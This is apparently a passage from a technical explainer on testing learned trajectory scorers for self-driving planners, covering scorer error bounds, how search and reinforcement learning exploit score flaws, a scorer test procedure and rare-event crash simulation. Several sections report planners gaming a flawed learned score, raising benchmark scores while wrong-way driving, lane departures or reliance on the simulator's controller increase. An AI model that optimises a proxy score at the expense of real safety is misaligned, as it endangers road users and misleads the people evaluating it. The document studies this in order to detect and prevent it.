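Suppose a pool contains three candidates that break a rule, and the scorer has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent. Three is realistic because DiffusionDrive proposes 20 trajectories per scene, and about a sixth of them fail the collision rule. A pool of 4,096 candidates would contain 41 violations if 1 per cent broke the rule, and 410 if 10 per cent did.

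| Violating candidates in the pool | Scorer misses 5% | Scorer misses 1% | Scorer misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 41 | 88% | 34% | 4% |
| 410 | Over 99.99% | 98% | 34% |

The table shows how often a scene contains a missed violation. The car commits the violation only if that candidate also outscores every safe one. This happens more often than it would by chance, because breaking a rule, such as running a red light, often saves time.

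But errors in the same scene are rarely independent. If the scorer misses all three violations because the cameras can't resolve the van's open door, the share of scenes with a missed violation stays near 5 per cent. The only way to find the real share is to count how often the chosen trajectory breaks a rule. Li and colleagues found that MeanFuser with a learned scorer did so in 3 to 4 per cent of scenes.

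#### A bound on the damage

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove how far a choice can fall short of its score. Take a pool of N candidates, and let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across that pool. The predicted gain is the top candidate's score minus the average score of the pool. The true gain is at least

predicted gain − σ√(N − 1)

A single missed violation is the worst case this formula allows. Suppose a scorer gives one collision a 1 instead of a 0 and scores the other 4,095 candidates correctly. Its accuracy is 99.98 per cent and σ is 0.016. But √4,095 is about 64, so the true gain can be a full point lower than predicted, which happens if the planner chooses the collision.

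Bakshi and Bose also measured the effect in simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer. Their planner sampled 256 action sequences around a policy copied from demonstrations, scored them with a model trained on pairwise comparisons, and gave more weight to those with better scores. As they increased that weight, the true return fell by up to 76 per cent, even though the scoring models agreed with 75 to 97 per cent of the comparisons held back for testing. With a scoring model trained on human comparisons, the planner never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the copied policy alone opened it in 10 out of 10.

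The search itself was not the main cause. With a perfect scorer, stronger search raised the return on a running task from 884 to 980, although it lowered the return on a hopping task because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead. Increasing the number of synthetic comparisons to 2,000 made stronger search safe on the drawer task, but on a plate-sliding task the return still fell from 977 to 319.

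These robots don't drive, and their scorers learned from far fewer labels than NAVSIM's formulas can supply. But the argument doesn't depend on the task, and one finding is directly useful for driving: labelling the planner's own trajectories helped more than any other remedy. The scorer's accuracy on held-out data did not predict its errors on the trajectories the planner proposed.

### What reinforcement learning does to a flawed score

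Testing a score by choosing from a pool of proposals can reveal only the errors that the pool contains. Reinforcement learning also changes the pool, because the planner learns to propose whatever scores well.

A common form of training keeps the new planner close to the old one. Its best solution gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

old probability × exp(score/β)

where a smaller β lets the planner move further. Suppose a planner waits behind the van in 99 of 100 cases and clips it once. The scorer is the one fitted to safe passes, which gave clipping 0.95, and waiting gets 0.79. With β = 0.05, training raises the share of collisions from 1 to 20 per cent. With β = 0.02 it reaches 97 per cent. A scorer that gave clipping a 0 would have almost eliminated it in both cases.

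#### Searching a learned score

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents TOAD, a method that starts from a planner's proposals and repeatedly searches for trajectories with a higher learned score. The robot experiments showed the risks of this kind of search, but it can work for driving: TOAD improved the benchmark results of seven planners, including in closed loop.

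Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined the trajectories the search found. When the scorer predicted the first PDM score, which has no rule about driving direction, the top-scored trajectories gained PDM score but drove against the traffic more often, and their extended PDM score fell. TOAD also penalises discomfort and distance from the original proposals when it makes its final choice, and the trajectory it chose kept to the correct side more often than the top-scored one. When the scorer predicted the extended PDM score, which includes the direction rule, compliance with that rule rose slightly. The damage therefore came largely from a rule missing in the labels, and staying near the original proposals limited it.

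#### Training on the benchmark's score

Zhu and colleagues also compared released planners before and after reinforcement learning on rewards that mostly used the PDM score. Training raised the PDM score of the smaller version of ReCogDrive from 86.3 to 90.5, but direction compliance fell from 98.0 to 96.7 and lane keeping from 86.0 to 80.2. Another planner, NoRD, improved on nearly every measure, perhaps because it started from a much lower score.

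The planners then drove for four seconds in each of 288 difficult scenes, replanning every half second. In one version, a simulated controller steered the car along each plan, as in the benchmark. In the other, the software placed the car exactly at the planned positions. The table gives the PDM score before and after optimisation, which was search for TOAD and reinforcement learning for the rest.

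| Planner | With the controller | Placed exactly on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, 8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| TOAD | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

Training reduced the number of Qwen-Drive runs that left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised the number from 26 to 111 without it. In an earlier set of runs without the controller, 83 per cent of the trained planner's plans predicted a slowdown, but the next plan, half a second later, typically replaced it with a higher speed.

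No real car follows its plan exactly, so the right-hand column doesn't predict how these planners would perform on the road. The gains with the controller also appeared in closed loop. But a real car's controller differs from the simulated one, and three of the five planners had come to depend on how the simulator carries out their plans. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) provides similar evidence. Of the versions it compared, the planner trained on a trajectory reward had the highest open-loop score but the lowest success rate in closed loop. Training that updated the car's state after each plan raised the success rate from 82.2 per cent for the released planner to 95.2 per cent.

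Scores based on human ratings also have gaps. Waymo's rating score compares a planner's path with human-rated paths only at three and five seconds, and uses the best match. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a planner trained on this score could drift at other times, or learn to fit whichever rated path is easiest. For training, the paper compares the paths at every second and replaces the best match with an average that favours highly rated paths.

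### A test procedure

The following tests check for different faults, and a scorer can pass one and fail another. Each test needs scenes held out from training.

#### Graded steps across the boundary

The test starts with a safe pass and shifts it towards the van in small steps until the car overlaps the van. It can be built like the designed training samples, using NAVSIM's simulated car to set the labels, but it needs more steps. The scores in this table are invented to show three kinds of failure.

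| Clearance | Correct | Boundary in the wrong place | Too gradual | Insensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| −2 cm | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| −10 cm | 0 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| −40 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.93 |

If the boundary is in the wrong place, the training data needs more examples close to it. A gradual fall in the score is a fault only if it is wider than the uncertainty in the car's measurements. With the 10-centimetre standard error assumed earlier, the score should be close to its maximum at 20 centimetres and close to zero at −20 centimetres.

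A score that barely responds to an infraction usually has no rule for it. Zhu and colleagues found 42 pairs of trajectories in which one kept to its lane and the other travelled an average of 8.8 metres against traffic. The trajectories in each pair were nearly the same on everything else the PDM score measures, and the average difference in score was 0.00002.

#### Types withheld from training

No training set contains every kind of violation, so the developer needs to know how well the scorer detects new kinds. To test this, the developer can remove from the training set every example of one kind, such as collisions with cyclists, then retrain the scorer and measure its recall on that kind. If recall drops from 99 to 40 per cent, the scorer has learned to recognise collisions with familiar objects but little about collisions in general.

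If a scorer has a separate output for each rule, removing a rule also removes its output. The developer therefore has to withhold a kind of violation that falls under a remaining rule, such as collisions with cyclists under the collision rule. If the scorer is built on a pretrained model, a good result may also come from the pretraining data. That is welcome, but it is weaker evidence of how the scorer will handle violations that are rare in the pretraining data too.

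#### Worse crashes should score lower

The developer builds pairs of crashes that differ in one respect, such as hitting a van at 2 m/s versus 14 m/s, or mounting an empty kerb versus hitting a pedestrian. They then measure the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the right order. Guessing would get 50 per cent of them right.

Two failures are likely. The scorer may give both crashes nearly the same value, as the PDM score does by design. Or it may give a higher value to the faster crash, because the car covers more distance before the impact and so gets more credit for progress. The second failure is worse, since training would teach the planner to speed up.

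#### Closed-loop runs

The developer trains or steers a planner with the learned score, lets it drive, and checks for collisions and other violations using exact positions instead of the score. It is a warning sign if the score keeps rising during training while collisions also rise or the car stops moving. Repeating the runs with a different controller would reveal the dependence on the controller that Zhu and colleagues found.

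Results should also be reported separately for each situation. In tests by Seyam and colleagues, DiffusionDrive's overall collision rate before retraining was 37.5 per cent, but the rate was 7 per cent with a stationary vehicle, 57 per cent with an oncoming vehicle and 50 per cent with a vehicle coming from the side.

#### Comparison with the best candidate

When the chosen trajectory breaks a rule, either the scorer ranked a better candidate too low or the planner didn't propose one. Scoring every candidate with the exact rules shows which happened. In tests by Li and colleagues, the trajectory chosen from MeanFuser's pool left the drivable area in 1.73 per cent of scenes. In 0.85 per cent of scenes, all eight candidates left it, so no scorer could have prevented the failure. For DiffusionDrive, with 20 candidates, the figures were 2.30 and 0.68 per cent. A better scorer could therefore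 prevent about half of MeanFuser's failures and 70 per cent of DiffusionDrive's. This slightly overstates what is possible, because a candidate that stays in the drivable area may break another rule.

Repeating the same comparison with larger pools can reveal exploitation of the scorer's errors. A sound scorer makes better choices when it has more candidates. If the predicted score of the chosen trajectory keeps rising while its true score falls, the scorer is choosing the extra candidates mostly because it overrates them. In one of the robot experiments by Bakshi and Bose, taking the highest-scored of 16 or more actions was worse than taking a single random action near the copied policy's action.

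### Rare-event simulation

The tests so far show which mistakes a scorer makes, but not how often the resulting planner would crash in ordinary traffic. Estimating that rate by simulating ordinary traffic is slow. If a crash occurs in 1 of every 100,000 runs on average, estimating the rate with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about 10 million runs.

Importance sampling makes dangerous traffic more common in the simulation and corrects for it afterwards. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides the procedure into four steps:

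1. Start from the natural probability p₀(x) of each traffic situation x, and choose a harsher distribution q(x).
2. Draw N situations from q.
3. Run the planner in each, and record I(x) = 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.
4. Estimate the natural crash probability as

p̂ = (1/N) Σ [p₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × I(xᵢ)

For example, suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one encounter in 1,000, and the planner crashes in 2 per cent of those encounters and no others. The true crash probability is 0.00002, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no crash. If half of the simulated encounters are cut-ins, 10,000 runs contain about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and the estimate is 100 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00002. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million runs to produce as many crashes.

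The method depends on guessing correctly where the crashes are. Suppose the planner also crashes in one in 100,000 encounters without a cut-in. The true crash probability is then about 0.00003. The 5,000 runs without a cut-in have only a 5 per cent chance of containing such a crash, so the estimate will usually be a third too low. If one does occur, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to more than seven times the true value.

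#### Letting software find the dangerous traffic

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, find q automatically with the cross-entropy method. This method runs a batch of simulations, picks the most dangerous few per cent, shifts q towards them and repeats. They tested two planners on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of California motorway with five other vehicles. The method shifted q towards scenarios in which the other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it drove 20 per cent faster. Dangerous encounters, those with a very short time to collision, became 2 to 20 times as frequent.

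The method reduces computing by less than this suggests. For a planner without cameras, 100,000 reweighted runs gave an estimate of 20 in a million for the rarest event, with a standard error of 9. The same number of ordinary runs gave a standard error of 14. But finding q had taken up to 500,000 runs, and using all 600,000 for ordinary simulation would have given a standard error of about 5. The method was more efficient for the camera-based planner, where 20,000 runs were enough to find q. Another 50,000 gave an estimate of 59 in a million with a standard error of 18, while ordinary simulation gave 113 in a million with a standard error of 46.

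Seven of the eight published estimates are lower than those from ordinary simulation. The eight estimates aren't independent, because those for different thresholds share the same runs, but a sampler that rarely generates some kinds of dangerous situation would produce this pattern. The definition of danger also affected what the software found. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the car's centre, which gives lower values for sideswipes than for head-on or rear-end crashes, and sideswipes were common in the results.

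#### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling becomes unstable when a drive contains many decisions by other drivers, because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights of its decisions. If each weight has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the variance of the product is 1.6 after 10 independent decisions and nearly 200 million after 200. Liu and Feng say this is why most such tests cover only short scenes with few vehicles.

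The dense reinforcement learning of Feng and colleagues avoids most of this growth by changing other drivers' behaviour only at critical moments. At all other times the simulated vehicles drive naturally, so those decisions have a weight of exactly 1. A neural network, trained only on critical moments, learns when a nearby vehicle should be more likely to make a dangerous move. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, gives the example of another driver running a red light.

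Feng and colleagues report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. They also used it with a physical car on two test tracks. The car's mechanics and controller were real, which addresses part of the problem that Zhu and colleagues found, but the other vehicles and their drivers were simulated.

### How far the results depend on the traffic model

Measuring recall on annotated violations requires only one assumption about how other drivers behave, that they follow their recorded paths. Closed-loop collision rates depend on the chosen situations and on how the other vehicles react. An estimated crash rate for ordinary traffic is the most sensitive of the three to the traffic model, because it weights each crash by its natural probability p₀.

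In the cut-in example, suppose drivers really cut in once in 500 encounters instead of once in 1,000. The weight of each crash doubles, and so does the estimated crash rate. Liu and Feng warn that such errors are hard to avoid for behaviour with a probability near one in a million, because even a tiny absolute error is large relative to that probability. The learned traffic model from Leeds shows how large these errors can get, with tens of thousands of simulated crashes a year at one junction.

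O'Kelly and colleagues learned p₀ from videos of motorway traffic. The videos contain only human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car, so p₀ could be wrong. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the estimated probability would then mean little, but argue that the search would still find dangerous situations. This is reasonable, since a crash after a sharp cut-in is a fault worth fixing whether such cut-ins happen once in 500 encounters or once in 1,000.

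A developer can check this dependence without new simulations, because p₀ affects only the weights. Reweighting the same 100 crashes for both cut-in rates gives a crash probability between 0.00002 and 0.00004. If the planner is acceptable at only one end of that range, the developer has to find out how often people cut in, because more simulated runs won't settle the question.
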